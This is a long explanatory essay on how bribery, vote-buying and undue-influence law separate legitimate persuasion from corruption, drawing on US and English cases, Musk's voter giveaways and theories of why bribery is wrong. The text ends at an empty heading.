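The U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell v. United States* (2016) describes $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits that Virginia's governor, Bob McDonnell, and his wife received from Jonnie Williams, whose company sold the nutritional supplement Anatabloc. Williams bought McDonnell's wife $20,000 worth of designer clothing, and a Rolex for her to give her husband. He also agreed to her requests for a $50,000 loan and $15,000 towards her daughter's wedding. Williams wanted Virginia's public universities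 to study the supplement. McDonnell introduced him to the state's health secretary, arranged for an aide to attend a meeting and hosted events at the Governor's Mansion. The aide later sent Williams what she called a "polite blow-off" email.

The jury convicted McDonnell, but the Supreme Court unanimously vacated his convictions because the trial judge had defined "official act" too broadly. An official act is a decision or action on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power. Whether a university would begin a study of Anatabloc was such a matter, but "Virginia business and economic development" was too general. Setting up a meeting, hosting an event or calling another official is not an official act by itself. Pressing another official to approve the study, or agreeing to do so, would be.

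Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that conscientious officials arrange meetings for constituents all the time. If each meeting were an official act, a constituent who had once bought the official lunch might hesitate to ask for help. The Court left open whether the evidence could support a conviction under the correct definition of an official act, and the government later dropped the case.

The distinction is hard to apply when the official making the call outranks the person receiving it. If a governor asks a health secretary to meet Mr Williams, the secretary may take it as a request to help Mr Williams, and jurors have to decide which the governor meant.

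*McDonnell* also does not limit every federal bribery charge. Section 201(b) separately covers payments that induce a federal official to violate an official duty. Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal* reports that the D.C. Circuit, in *United States v. Paitsel*, found *McDonnell*'s definition irrelevant to that provision.

### Thirteen thousand dollars after the contract

In 2013 the city of Portage, Indiana, awarded a truck dealership two contracts for garbage trucks, worth about $1.1 million together. Trial evidence showed that the mayor, James Snyder, had put an inexperienced friend in charge of the bidding and that the friend had tailored the specifications to suit the dealership. Soon after the second award, Snyder visited the dealership's owners, said "I need money" and asked for $15,000. They gave him $13,000.

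Snyder said this was a consulting fee, but dealership employees testified that he had done no consulting. A jury convicted him under section 666, and the judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison.

The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that section 666 covers bribes but not gratuities. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that the section contains the word "corruptly", which appears in the federal bribery provision but not in the gratuity provision. Congress had borrowed the gratuity provision's wording for section 666 in 1984, but replaced it two years later. Under the prosecutors' reading, a school board member could get ten years in prison for a gift that would expose a Cabinet secretary to only two.

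The section does say "influenced or rewarded", and people usually give rewards afterwards. Kavanaugh answered that an official may agree to a bribe before the act and collect it later. "Rewarded" prevents that official from arguing that the money came too late to influence anything. The test is therefore when the two sides made the agreement. Justice Jackson, in dissent, thought this reading strained. She pointed out that Congress had called its 1986 changes "technical and minor", a description that does not fit legalising a whole class of payments.

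She also noted that the trial judge had found enough evidence for a jury to infer an agreement before the contracts, so the facts may have amounted to bribery even on the majority's reading.

Quinn Emanuel describes how the First Circuit applied *Snyder* to Ángel Pérez-Otero, a mayor in Puerto Rico who took envelopes of cash from a construction company's owner. Once, he put $5,000 in his socks and said the company could "have one" of three upcoming contracts. He argued that other payments were gratuities because the company had already won its road contract. The judges upheld his convictions because a late payment can still fulfil an earlier agreement. They also rejected his claim that the envelopes were campaign contributions. The owner gave his actual campaign contributions to the campaign director.

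### A bribe that bought nothing

In August 2017, Charles Cui needed a permit for a thirty-foot sign outside a Chicago liquor store he leased out. The city had refused it, putting his rental income and up to $2 million in city financing at risk. He emailed Edward Burke, a powerful alderman who also ran a law firm that handled property tax appeals, and got no reply. According to Judge St. Eve's opinion in *United States of America v. Charles Cui* (2026), Cui then told a friend that he would offer Burke a tax appeal, "which will be a big bite", and told his existing tax lawyer that he needed Burke's favour and would return the case after a year.

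Burke took the work and had his assistant contact the buildings department, but the city still refused the permit. Burke's firm failed to reduce Cui's taxes, so Cui owed it nothing under their contingency agreement. A jury still convicted Cui of bribery and other offences, and the judge sentenced him to 32 months in prison. The jury convicted Burke on thirteen counts arising from these and other dealings, and he got 24 months. Bribery doesn't require a changed decision or a completed payment. The legal work was real, but this didn't help Cui because he had offered it to obtain Burke's influence.

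On appeal, Cui argued that the jury instructions should have required an exchange. They required only that he intended to influence or reward an official "in connection with" government business. The Seventh Circuit agreed that, after *Snyder*, section 666 requires a corrupt intent to enter a quid pro quo. But it held in January 2026 that no "magic words" are necessary and that "in connection with" can convey this requirement.

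That seems doubtful as a general rule, because people also give thank-you presents in connection with permits. The government conceded at oral argument that the phrase could cause problems when the evidence suggested a gratuity, and the judges asked the committee that drafts standard instructions to review it. The wording mattered less in Cui's case, because he had offered the tax work before Burke did anything about the sign.

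### An official on retainer

A company may pay for an official's general goodwill without naming any particular vote. Judge Scudder's opinion in *United States of America v. Michael J. Madigan* (2026) concerns a long-serving speaker of the Illinois House. Between 2011 and 2019, the electricity company ComEd directed more than $3 million to Madigan's associates, including five friends who did little or no work. During the same period, he helped the company get laws that made its rates more predictable. On a recorded call, one lobbyist predicted that Madigan would stop helping if the payments stopped but would never say so.

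Madigan relied on a Second Circuit rule that an official must promise action on a particular question, not merely help "as the opportunity to do so arises". The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether the rule was right, because it held in April 2026 that the jury could identify one such question, ComEd's struggle to control its energy rates. That question is broad, covering several bills over eight years. But the Second Circuit's rule, strictly applied, would favour the official who sells the most. A legislator who promised one vote for $5,000 would be guilty, while one who took $5,000 a month to help with whatever came up might not be.

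The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Michael J. Madigan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) lists McDonnell and Snyder among those who filed a brief when Madigan petitioned the Court. The Court declined to hear the case on December 7, 2026, without explanation, as Miller (2026) reports in *US Supreme Court declines to take up Madigan's appeal*.

### One builder, five approaches

Suppose Nora wants a permit for an apartment building, and Hale sits on the city council that will vote on it. The city receives federal aid and the project is worth millions, so section 666 applies.

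Nora can show Hale a traffic study and argue that the city needs homes. She can also mention that her future tenants will remember how he voted. In both cases she offers him only reasons, some of them political, and commits no crime.

She can pay a lobbyist $10,000 to make the same case better. The money goes to the lobbyist, and Hale receives only the argument. It would be different if Hale told her to hire his cousin for a job with no duties in return for the vote. As in Madigan, an official can take a bribe even when someone else receives the money.

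She can donate $1,000 to Hale's campaign within the legal limits, hoping he will be grateful. Under *McCormick*, the donation is lawful unless Hale promises to act in return. If he says he will support the permit only in exchange for her donation, he has made the exchange explicit.

If Nora offers Hale $5,000 in cash for his vote, she commits bribery even if he refuses, because the offer alone is an offence. If he takes the money in exchange for his vote, he cannot defend himself by saying the building deserved a permit and he would have approved it anyway.

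Finally, Nora can wait until Hale has voted yes and then send him $5,000. The payment is a bribe if they agreed on it before the vote. Otherwise, neither has violated section 666, though state or city rules may forbid the gift. If Hale were a federal official deciding on a federal permit, each of them could face up to two years in prison under section 201(c) for the thank-you payment.

The payment looks the same with or without an agreement, so the jury has to infer whether one existed from evidence such as earlier messages, false invoices and attempts at concealment.

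### Is the line too narrow?

The fair-warning argument is strongest for small gifts. Section 666 covers about 19 million state and local officials. Kavanaugh asked whether a county commissioner who voted for new school athletic facilities could accept a $200 gift card, or whether students could take a public college professor out for a steak dinner. The government answered that only "wrongful" gratuities were criminal, but that word would give the professor little help in judging whether the dinner was legal.

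Jackson replied that the word "corruptly" already protects such people. In the *Arthur Andersen* shredding case, the Supreme Court had connected the word with consciousness of wrongdoing, and an official who innocently accepts a gift card isn't conscious of doing wrong. But the Seventh Circuit, where Snyder's case arose, defines "corruptly" in section 666 more loosely. Its precedents required only that the official understood the payment as a bribe or reward for official business, and the commissioner would understand that. Jackson's answer would therefore have worked only if the Court had also tightened the definition.

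Kavanaugh's other main concern was federalism. States and cities set their own gift limits, such as $75 in Colorado and $50 in Massachusetts, and an official who obeyed the local limit could still have faced federal prosecution. This is a good reason to protect a $50 gift, but a weaker one to protect a $13,000 payment that the mayor asked for. Congress could address most of the majority's objections by creating a separate gratuity offence for local officials, with a minimum value and a short maximum sentence.

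A rule that depends on a prior agreement is also easy to evade when the same people deal with each other repeatedly. If a contractor pays the mayor after every contract, each payment can be both a reward for that contract and an inducement for the next, and neither person has to mention the next one. The owner who paid Pérez-Otero testified that, after winning the road contract, he kept paying to "keep the relation alive".

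*McDonnell* raises the different problem of officials selling access. Officials have limited time, and if they give it to people who pay, they will hear only one side of many questions. A judge who hears only one party has the same problem, but a governor has no duty to hear everyone. The Supreme Court ruled that a meeting alone is not an official act, so even an openly sold meeting falls outside this kind of bribery. The Court could instead have protected ordinary meetings by requiring strict proof that the official traded the meeting for the gift.

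The best defence of the rule is that politicians sell similar access at fundraising dinners. A donor who pays $5,000 for a seat near the governor expects a conversation, so a law against selling meetings might also criminalise the dinner. This will not reassure people who think such dinners are corrupt, and they now have less room to regulate the dinners through campaign finance law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down limits on the money that parties spend in coordination with their own candidates. According to Vladeck, in *237. Last Week's Other News*, the majority's main reason was that only preventing quid pro quo corruption can justify campaign finance restrictions. The National Law Review notes that disclosure rules and limits on individual donations remain.

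### What makes bribery wrong?

Stuart Green argues in *Lying, Cheating, and Stealing* (2006) that bribery is wrong because it involves disloyalty. An official owes loyalty to the public, and by taking a bribe agrees to serve the payer instead. The briber does wrong by inducing that disloyalty. The theory correctly treats Nora's traffic study as legitimate persuasion, because Hale can be persuaded by it and remain loyal to the public. It also explains why the bribe is wrong even if Hale keeps the money and votes as he would have anyway, because he has still offered his loyalty for money.

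But disloyalty alone is too broad to define bribery. If Hale approves a bad building because Nora is an old friend, he betrays the public even though he takes no money. A legislator who slowly adopts the views of the donors she dines with may also betray the public, perhaps without noticing.

Deborah Hellman's *A Theory of Bribery* (2017) defines bribery, roughly, as trading something that belongs to one sphere of life for something that belongs to another, as when an official trades public power for private wealth. This explains why two legislators may trade votes on a bridge and a hospital, since both votes belong to politics. Cui's offer crossed the boundary between spheres because he wanted to trade private legal business for political influence.

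Campaign contributions are harder to classify, since the money comes from private wealth but pays for political speech. Whether a donation made in return for a vote crosses the boundary depends on whether money is a proper part of democratic politics. Daniel Lowenstein argued in *Political Bribery and the Intermediate Theory of Politics* (1985) that the usual elements of bribery, taken literally, fit many ordinary contributions, because donors intend to influence officials. To exclude them, a court needs some view of how politics should work.

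Hellman's account seems the better guide to lobbying because it identifies what Cui did that a lobbyist with a good argument does not do. Green's account better explains why the public should mind bribery. Neither settles what to do about the fundraising dinner, and Lowenstein gives a good reason to doubt that a definition of bribery could settle it.

### Improper performance in English law

The UK's Bribery Act 2010 uses a different test, based on improper performance. A person commits an offence by offering or giving an advantage to induce someone to perform a function improperly, or to reward them for having done so. Performance is improper if it breaches an expectation of good faith or impartiality, or one that arises from a position of trust, judged by what a reasonable person in the UK would expect. The Act covers private business as well as public office.

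Snyder would have had more trouble under this Act because, if he improperly steered the contracts to the dealership, accepting a reward for it would be an offence even without a prior agreement. A resident who sends an official a modest gift as thanks for an honest decision would usually commit no offence. The Act also covers a giver who knows or believes that merely accepting the advantage would be improper, so Nora could not excuse a cash payment to Hale by showing that her building deserved its permit.

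This test fits the Snyder case better than a rule about the timing of an agreement, but it gives officials less warning about what is illegal. Jurors have to decide what a reasonable person expects, which is easy for cash in a sock but much harder for a donor's dinner with a minister, because reasonable people disagree about what to expect of politicians.

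## Why may candidates promise benefits but not pay for votes?

Voters can take bribes too, but candidates often offer them money legally. Suppose Rosa is running for county commissioner. She may promise her neighbour Walt that she will cut his property tax by $200 a year if she wins, but she may not give him $20 to vote for her. Rosa wants Walt's vote and Walt wants the money in both cases, and the legal offer is the larger one, so neither their motives nor the amount can explain the difference.

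### Paying people to vote or register

Two federal statutes forbid the $20 payment. Section 10307(c) of Title 52 of the U.S. Code, *Voting and Elections*, makes it a crime to pay, offer to pay or accept payment "either for registration to vote or for voting". The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The section applies only to elections held at least partly to fill a federal office, so it would cover Rosa if voters were also choosing a U.S. senator that day.

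Section 597 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Expenditures to influence voting* (2023), makes it a crime to pay or offer to pay somebody to vote, not to vote, or to vote for or against a candidate. It is also a crime for a voter to ask for or accept such a payment. The maximum prison term is one year, or two if the violation was wilful.

Under either section, Rosa can commit a crime without telling Walt whom to vote for. If the law banned only payments for choosing a particular candidate, she could offer $20 to everyone who voted, but only in neighbourhoods that favour her. Because the ballot is secret, she could also check much more easily whether Walt voted than how he voted. The same rule seems to prohibit a café from giving free coffee to anyone with an "I voted" sticker, though that may look excessive.

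### Carl Brown's salary

The leading case on campaign promises is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982). In August 1979 Carl Brown was challenging Earl Hartlage for a county commissioner's seat in Kentucky. At a televised press conference, Brown said the part-time job was not worth $20,000 a year and accused Hartlage of leading a move to more than double commissioners' pay. Brown and his running mate, Bill Creech, promised to cut their own salaries and save taxpayers $36,000 in their first term.

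Kentucky law forbade candidates to promise anything of value in return for a vote. In *Sparks v. Boggs* (1960), a Kentucky court had applied this to candidates who promised to serve for $1 a year and vote to give the savings to charities. The theory was that candidates who promise to take a lower salary are offering money to every taxpayer, because lower salaries mean lower taxes. Four days after making their promise, Brown and Creech learned that it might be illegal and withdrew it, calling the law a "silly provision". Brown won by 10,151 votes, and Creech lost.

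Hartlage asked the courts to void the election. The trial judge found a violation but thought Brown had been "fairly elected", partly because Creech had made the same promise and lost. The Kentucky Court of Appeals reversed. It held that the retraction made no difference and that the trial judge had no discretion to weigh the seriousness of the violation against the voters' choice. But it saw some appeal in Brown's objection that, by this reasoning, any promise of cheaper government might be an attempt to buy votes.

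All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Kentucky had violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Justice William Brennan, writing for seven of them, accepted that a state may ban vote buying, since no democracy chooses its leaders by "auction or barter". But Brown had made his promise openly, so Hartlage could criticise it and voters could examine it. The money would have come from public funds, not Brown's "own pocketbook", after officials had approved the cut in good faith. All taxpayers would have benefited, including those who voted for Hartlage. The promise depended on Brown's winning the election, not on how any individual voted.

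Brennan added that voters may properly vote for their own benefit, as long as they expect to get it through the normal processes of government. If only the people who voted in Brown's race had shared the $36,000, each would have received about 20 cents, but Brennan's reasoning would also protect a promise to cut taxes by thousands of dollars.

Kentucky's rule had two other possible justifications. One was that if candidates competed by offering to work for less, only the rich could afford to serve. In an 1883 Kansas case, a judge had called such offers more insidious than cash because they distract voters from the candidates' fitness for office. Brennan replied that a state may forbid officials to change their salaries during a term, as Kentucky did, but may not stop candidates from discussing the subject.

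The other justification was that the promise was misleading, because the salary was fixed by law and Brown could not cut it. But Kentucky imposed a kind of strict liability: a candidate who made an honest mistake and promptly corrected it would still lose the office. Brennan thought this would deter candidates from speaking freely, even though their opponents would usually point out any mistakes.

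### A million dollars for a signature

Unlike Brown, who only promised a benefit, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, paid voters, but he said he was paying for something other than votes. Before the 2024 presidential election, his political committee, America PAC, which supported Donald Trump, ran a petition in seven states supporting free speech and the right to bear arms. According to Fortune (2025), it promised $47 to voters who signed or got other people to sign, and later raised the sum to $100. On October 19 Musk announced that each day until the election, one signer would also receive $1 million.

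Only registered voters could sign, so anyone unregistered had to register to qualify for the money. That makes the offer look like payment for registration. But people who were already registered were paid only for a signature. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the first three winners of the $1 million were registered Republicans who had already voted. The money therefore could not have changed their votes, but it might still have encouraged other people to register and sign.

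It would be hard to argue that an offer paid for a signature rather than for registration if it were limited to people who registered that week, and fairly easy if it were limited to people who had registered before the announcement. America PAC's offer falls between the two, and it should probably count as payment for registration only if the committee meant the condition to bring in new voters. But the court cases over the 2024 payments were mainly about gambling, fraud and unpaid money.

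Philadelphia's district attorney sued to stop the giveaway as an illegal lottery. Musk's lawyer said the winners were "not chosen by chance" but selected as paid spokespeople. That statement helped against the lottery charge, but Musk had told the public that the committee would choose winners "randomly". The day before the election, a judge declined to stop the giveaway, finding that the prosecutors had not proved their case. America PAC eventually gave $18 million to 18 voters, according to a CNN report in Dawn.

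Petition signers then sued in Texas, alleging that Musk had tricked them into handing over their personal details. Christopher Young, who had discussed the programme's design with lawyers beforehand, testified that Musk's choice of words "surprised" him, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. In August 2026 Judge Robert Pitman let a fraud claim proceed and dismissed a related contract claim, according to CleanTechnica's *Famous US Automaker Faces The Music As Million-Dollar Vote Scheme Goes South* (2026). Levine's *Musk, America PAC Settle $1M Petition Giveaway Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the parties to two such cases agreed in October to settle on undisclosed terms. Musk and the committee deny the allegations.

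*Musk Beats Attorney's $1M PAC Giveaway Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that a Michigan federal judge dismissed a similar fraud suit in 2025 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the giveaway injured them. In another case, signers say they never received their $100 payments. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Potentially Liable in Presidential Election Bounty Suit* (2026) reports that Musk failed in January to escape a claim that he is personally liable for those payments.

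### The Green Bay cheques

Musk came closer to paying for votes in Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court election, where he supported Brad Schimel against Susan Crawford. Wisconsin law forbids offering, promising or giving people anything of value to get them to vote, as the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service explains. The threshold for value is $1, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk escapes bribery suit* (2026).

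Days before the election, Musk posted that he would hold a rally in Green Bay only for people who had voted, and would hand over two cheques for $1 million each "in appreciation for you taking the time to vote". Less than a day later he replaced the post with one that limited the rally to people who had signed his petition against "activist judges" and said the money would go to people who would advocate for the petition. The state's attorney general sued to stop him, but the courts refused. Musk handed over the cheques on March 30, and Crawford went on to win the election by ten points.

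In July 2026 the state's bipartisan elections commission voted 5-1 to refer the matter to prosecutors. It found probable cause to believe that the first post broke the law (Bauer, 2026, *Elon Musk's $1 million offers to voters in Wisconsin election*). The special prosecutor, Tim Gruenke, a Democrat, declined to bring charges in August. *Elon Musk won't face election bribery charges in Wisconsin, state prosecutor says* (ABC News, 2026) quotes him calling the post "a poorly worded statement" that Musk had corrected. Gruenke said that nobody had received anything for voting and that no jury would convict.

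His first reason is incomplete, because the law also covers offers. The words "in appreciation" don't make the money a harmless thank-you either, because people who had not yet voted could read the post, vote early and qualify for the rally. Gruenke's doubt about a conviction is more convincing, since prosecutors would have had to prove what Musk intended by a post that he withdrew within a day.

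A watchdog group, the Wisconsin Democracy Campaign, and two voters had also sued Musk. Judge Marc Hammer dismissed their case in November 2026 because they lacked standing, the right to sue over an injury one has personally suffered. *Wisconsin Judge Dismisses Election Bribery Lawsuit Against Elon Musk* (van Wagtendonk, 2026) reports that Hammer held that harm to the state's democracy was not "concrete enough". He did not decide whether the cheques were bribes, and the plaintiffs' lawyers say they will continue. The ruling leaves a gap in enforcement, because vote buying harms everyone who lives under the result without singling out anyone who could sue.

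### Four distinctions and their exceptions

Brennan's reasons suggest four ways to tell a promise from a payment, though none is enough on its own and he declined to turn them into a test.

Whether an offer is public or private doesn't settle whether it is legal. Musk's first post was public, and the elections commission still thought it was probably illegal. If Rosa advertised "$20 for every vote" on a billboard, she would still be buying votes. Publicity protects voters when it lets them hear a useful reply, for example that Rosa's tax cut would close the library. The obvious reply to an offer of $20 is an offer of $25, which doesn't protect them in that way. Rosa may also promise Walt a tax cut in private, at his front door.

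The number of people who would benefit doesn't determine whether a candidate's offer is legal. Suppose only twelve families live on Walt's street, and it floods every spring. Rosa may promise to repair the drains, although almost nobody else will benefit, but she may not offer $20 to every voter in the county.

*Conditional on winning or on voting.* Section 599 of Title 18 makes it a crime for a candidate to promise somebody a job to gain support, even if the promise depends on the candidate's winning, as it often will. Conversely, Australia makes money depend on voting by fining people who fail to vote without a good reason, but it treats supporters of every party alike.

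Whether a benefit would come from the government or from the candidate's own money may not settle whether the candidate can promise it. Section 600 forbids promising a job, contract or other benefit that an Act of Congress makes possible as a reward for political support, even though the government would deliver it, just as it would deliver a tax cut. A candidate who promised to draw the full salary and then hand part of it back would be giving away their own money, but taxpayers would gain exactly what Brown had promised. In a 1982 opinion, the North Dakota Attorney General concluded that the state's corrupt practices law covered elected officials who made such offers while seeking office, but warned that *Brown* raised significant First Amendment concerns.

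### What a sold vote costs other people

The condition on winning has exceptions, but it helps explain why a cash payment is harmful. Suppose a corrupt candidate would cost each of a county's 100,000 voters $100. Walt's vote almost certainly won't decide the election, so he can sell it for $20 and expect to be $20 better off. If everyone votes and 50,001 people reason the same way, the candidate buys the election for about $1 million and the voters lose $10 million. Each seller ends up $80 worse off, and everyone else loses $100.

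Walt keeps the $20 whoever wins, so it gives him no reason to think about how the candidate would govern. He gets Rosa's tax cut only if she wins, and then the rest of her programme affects him too. A promised job is closer to the $20, because one supporter gets all the benefit but shares the harm from a bad commissioner with the whole county.

Another argument against vote buying is that it would make political power less equal. Poor people would be more likely to sell, since $20 matters more to them, and rich buyers would gain power over the places that most need a government responsive to them. One objection is that the ban denies poor voters the $20 while leaving rich people free to spend money on elections, as Musk and groups he supported did in Wisconsin, where they spent at least $20 million. But voters can freely reject an advertisement, whereas someone who has sold a vote must either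 follow the buyer's wishes or break the deal.

A better test than any of the four distinctions might be whether people who vote for the other side would get the same benefit. They would get Brown's tax saving and the repaired drains, but not the $20 for supporting Rosa or the job reserved for a supporter. The test does not cover private payments for turning out, which people can collect however they vote, so the law needs a separate ban on those. The test also allows a governor to send every household a $200 rebate a week before an election. That may be a cynical use of public money, but the governor's opponents can criticize it, and their supporters can keep the $200 and still vote against the governor.

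## When does pressure undo a contract or a will?

People find it harder to refuse someone they depend on for meals, medicine and company than to refuse a candidate for office. The doctrine of undue influence lets a court set aside a contract, gift or will because another person's pressure or power spoiled the consent behind it. That person need not have committed a crime, and the court does not punish anyone.

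Suppose Edith, who is 88 and bedridden, gives her house to Grace, her paid carer of six years. Grace pays the bills from Edith's bank account and decides who may visit. Edith's two sons get nothing. Edith may have been grateful, or Grace may have threatened to leave, and nobody else heard their conversations. Whether the gift stands depends partly on whether Edith made it during her lifetime or in her will, and on which country's law applies.

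### Pressure and trust

The leading English authority on transactions made during a person's lifetime is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Lord Nicholls wrote that people constantly try to influence each other's decisions, and that the law limits the means they may use. A court will not uphold a transaction if the means used to obtain someone's consent make it unfair to treat that consent as an expression of free will. He thought the test could not be more precise, because people gain and use influence in too many ways.

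He described two broad kinds of case. In *actual undue influence*, one person overtly pressures another, for example with an unlawful threat. The victim can undo the transaction even if its terms were fair. In the other kind, one person takes unfair advantage of another's trust or dependence. There may be no visible pressure, because the trusting person agrees to whatever the other proposes. Lawyers often call this *presumed undue influence*, since the claimant usually relies on an inference instead of direct evidence.

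The classic example is *Allcard v Skinner*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1887. Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave almost all her property to its head, Miss Skinner. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without Skinner's permission. She left in 1879 and sued several years later for what remained of the money. Skinner had spent the rest on the sisterhood's charitable work, and the judges did not think greed had motivated her. They held that Allcard could have recovered the unspent part if she had acted promptly, but a majority ruled that she had waited too long.

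A gift can therefore fail even if the recipient meant well. In *Etridge*, however, Lord Nicholls said that undue influence has "a connotation of impropriety" and means that somebody has misused their influence. The two cases are consistent if it is misuse to accept nearly everything a devoted follower owns when she has had no outside advice.

### When the recipient has to explain

*Etridge* combined eight appeals. In each, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his business, and later said he had unduly influenced her.

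The person who alleges undue influence has to prove it. But Lord Nicholls held that two facts together will normally be enough, unless the other party has a satisfactory answer. The first is that the claimant trusted the other party with her financial affairs, or that the other party had gained ascendancy over her. The second is that the transaction calls for an explanation. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Lindley had described such a gift as one too large to account for by "friendship, relationship, charity, or other ordinary motives". Proving both facts shifts the evidential burden, so the other party must produce evidence to counter the inference of undue influence. The claimant must still prove her case on the evidence as a whole.

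In some relationships, the claimant need not prove influence, because the law conclusively presumes that parents have it over their children, solicitors over their clients and doctors over their patients. The law doesn't presume that they abused it. Lord Nicholls thought the law would deserve ridicule if parents had to justify every birthday present from a child, or solicitors every reasonable fee. A transaction needs a stronger explanation the more it disadvantages the vulnerable person.

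Husbands and wives are not on this list, because a large gift from a wife to her husband is not strange. She may also have a good reason to guarantee his debts if the family lives on the income from his business, so such a guarantee doesn't ordinarily call for an explanation. But a wife can still succeed by showing, for example, that she relied on her husband to make their financial decisions and that he put his own interests first.

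### What independent advice can do

A bank can lose its security if it should have known that a husband pressured his wife into giving it, even if the bank, like those in *Etridge*, pressured nobody itself. The House of Lords therefore ruled that whenever one member of a couple offers to guarantee the other's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to make sure that the guarantor understands the risk. It usually does this by getting written confirmation from a solicitor.

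The solicitor has to see the wife without her husband and explain in plain language that she could lose her home and go bankrupt. They should discuss how much she would owe and whether the couple has other assets. The solicitor must tell her that the decision is hers alone, and ask whether she wants to go ahead or would prefer to negotiate. If she insists on a foolish guarantee, the solicitor may advise against it but normally cannot veto it. But if it is "glaringly obvious" that somebody is grievously wronging her, the solicitor should stop acting for her.

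This procedure helps a wife who misunderstood the documents more than one who fears her husband. Lord Nicholls acknowledged that a person may understand a transaction fully and still enter it under undue influence. He also allowed the same solicitor to act for both spouses, mainly because a separate one would cost more. Banks could not investigate what couples said at home, and small businesses needed the loans.

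A court may set an agreement aside even when the people who made it had received advice. *Borkowski's Law of Succession* (Sloan, 2025) describes *Naidoo v Barton* (2023), in which a vulnerable couple made mutual wills at the suggestion of their son, who ran their business and had power of attorney over their affairs. Mutual wills bind the survivor not to change the arrangement, and the son was to inherit everything when the second parent died. The couple had received advice, but it had not ensured that they were exercising their own free will. The judge set the agreement aside, so the mother's later will, which left the son out, could take effect.

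### Forty hours without sleep

People can also exert undue influence without a special relationship of trust. The California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) concerned Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher. In June 1964 police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime in California, and he resigned the next day. A court dismissed the charges in July, but the school district refused to take him back.

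According to Odorizzi, the superintendent and the principal came to his apartment just after the police had questioned him and released him on bail, when he had not slept for 40 hours. They said they were trying to help, and that if he resigned at once, they would keep the arrest quiet and he could find another teaching job. They told him that otherwise the district would dismiss him and publicise the case, and that there was no time to consult a lawyer.

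The judges held that this was not duress, because the officials had threatened only to start dismissal proceedings, which they had a legal duty to do. Odorizzi had also not alleged all the elements of fraud. But he might have a claim for undue influence, which the judges described as excessive pressure on somebody vulnerable to it. They listed seven common signs of such "overpersuasion", and all seven fit his account. The discussion took place at an inappropriate time, the day after his arrest, and in an unusual place, his own home. The officials demanded an immediate decision and dwelt on the consequences of delay. There were two officials, Odorizzi had no adviser with him, and they told him he had no time to find one.

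The judges also explained how the district could have sought his resignation properly. The superintendent could have waited a day or two, called Odorizzi into the office during business hours and told him the district planned to file charges but he could resign instead. Odorizzi could then have talked to a lawyer and answered the next day. He would have faced much the same choice, but with time and help to think about it.

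The seven signs are evidence of undue influence, not a definition of it. A plumber who arrives at midnight to fix a burst pipe may also demand a quick decision from a tired customer with no adviser, but in that case the pipe creates the urgency. The judges cited *Moore v. Moore*, where a man's relatives persuaded his pregnant widow to sign away her share of his estate within two days of his funeral. The signing could have waited for weeks, which suggests that the relatives chose the moment because she was too distressed to resist.

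A person who merely regrets a decision has no claim, even if a charming saleswoman talked her into buying an unfashionable dress. The judges decided only that Odorizzi was entitled to try to prove his account, not whether it was true.

### Led but not driven

English law allows much more pressure on a testator, the person who makes a will. In *Hall v Hall* (1868), Sir James Wilde told a jury that a testator "may be led but not driven". He said people may appeal to a testator's affection, to gratitude for past services or to pity for someone who will otherwise be poor, but may not use pressure that overpowers the testator's volition "without convincing the judgment".

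A testator can be driven without violence. A later judge explained that someone close to death may be so weak that insistent talk alone makes them agree for the sake of quiet. The test is whether the testator, if free to speak, would say "this is not my wish, but I must do it". Knowingly telling the testator lies about a relative is a separate ground for setting aside a will, called fraudulent calumny.

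English courts do not presume undue influence over a will merely because the testator had a relationship of trust with the person who benefits. Wilde, by then Lord Penzance, gave one reason in *Parfitt v Lawless* (1872). Somebody who receives a gift during the giver's life takes part in the transaction and can usually explain it, but somebody who inherits may not have known that the will existed. Testators also keep their property while they are alive, and they can change their wills. Edith might need the value of her house to pay for a nursing home, so giving it away now is riskier than leaving it to Grace in her will.

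The Court of Appeal's *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024) shows how hard the English rule is to satisfy. Anna Rea used a wheelchair and depended on her daughter Rita, who had moved in to care for her after a heart attack in 2009. In 2015, when Anna was 85, she made a will leaving Rita the house and dividing the rest among her four children. Her 1986 will had divided everything equally among them. Rita booked the solicitor and sat in on the first meeting, and neither woman told Anna's three sons about the new will.

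The trial judge found undue influence, citing Anna's frailty, Rita's forceful personality, the secrecy and the fact that the will almost disinherited the sons. He also thought Rita had lied about how the will came about. The Court of Appeal reversed because all of this was at least as consistent with persuasion. Rita might have lied to hide the fact that she had encouraged her mother, even though such encouragement was legal. Anna had told her solicitor and her doctor that she wanted Rita to have the house. She had also rejected several of Rita's suggestions and changed the draft at a meeting that Rita did not attend. The judges said coercion must be more probable than any other explanation, and that courts will often be right to start by assuming coercion is unlikely.

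Challengers sometimes win without direct evidence. The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence* describes a case in which Ceri Jones had distanced her mother from family, friends, social workers and the police. Her mother signed the will without a lawyer or doctor involved, and the judge held it invalid.

### American presumptions

US courts also distinguish persuasion from coercion, but many make coercion easier to prove. Section 8.3 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Property* (2003), an influential summary of US law, defines undue influence on wills and lifetime gifts as influence that overcame the donor's free will and caused a gift the donor would not otherwise have made. Its commentary supports a presumption of undue influence if the alleged wrongdoer had a confidential relationship with the donor and the circumstances were suspicious. Suspicious circumstances can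 include the donor's weakness, the recipient's help in preparing the will, secrecy or haste, a lack of independent advice, and a gift that a reasonable person would consider unnatural or unfair.

The rules vary by state. The Supreme Court of California has held that even strong general influence over a testator is not enough to undo a will unless someone used that influence directly to procure it. Motive and opportunity do not prove that someone did. California courts presume undue influence only if the beneficiary had the testator's confidence, took an active part in procuring the will, and profited unduly from it.

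### The Law Commission's proposal

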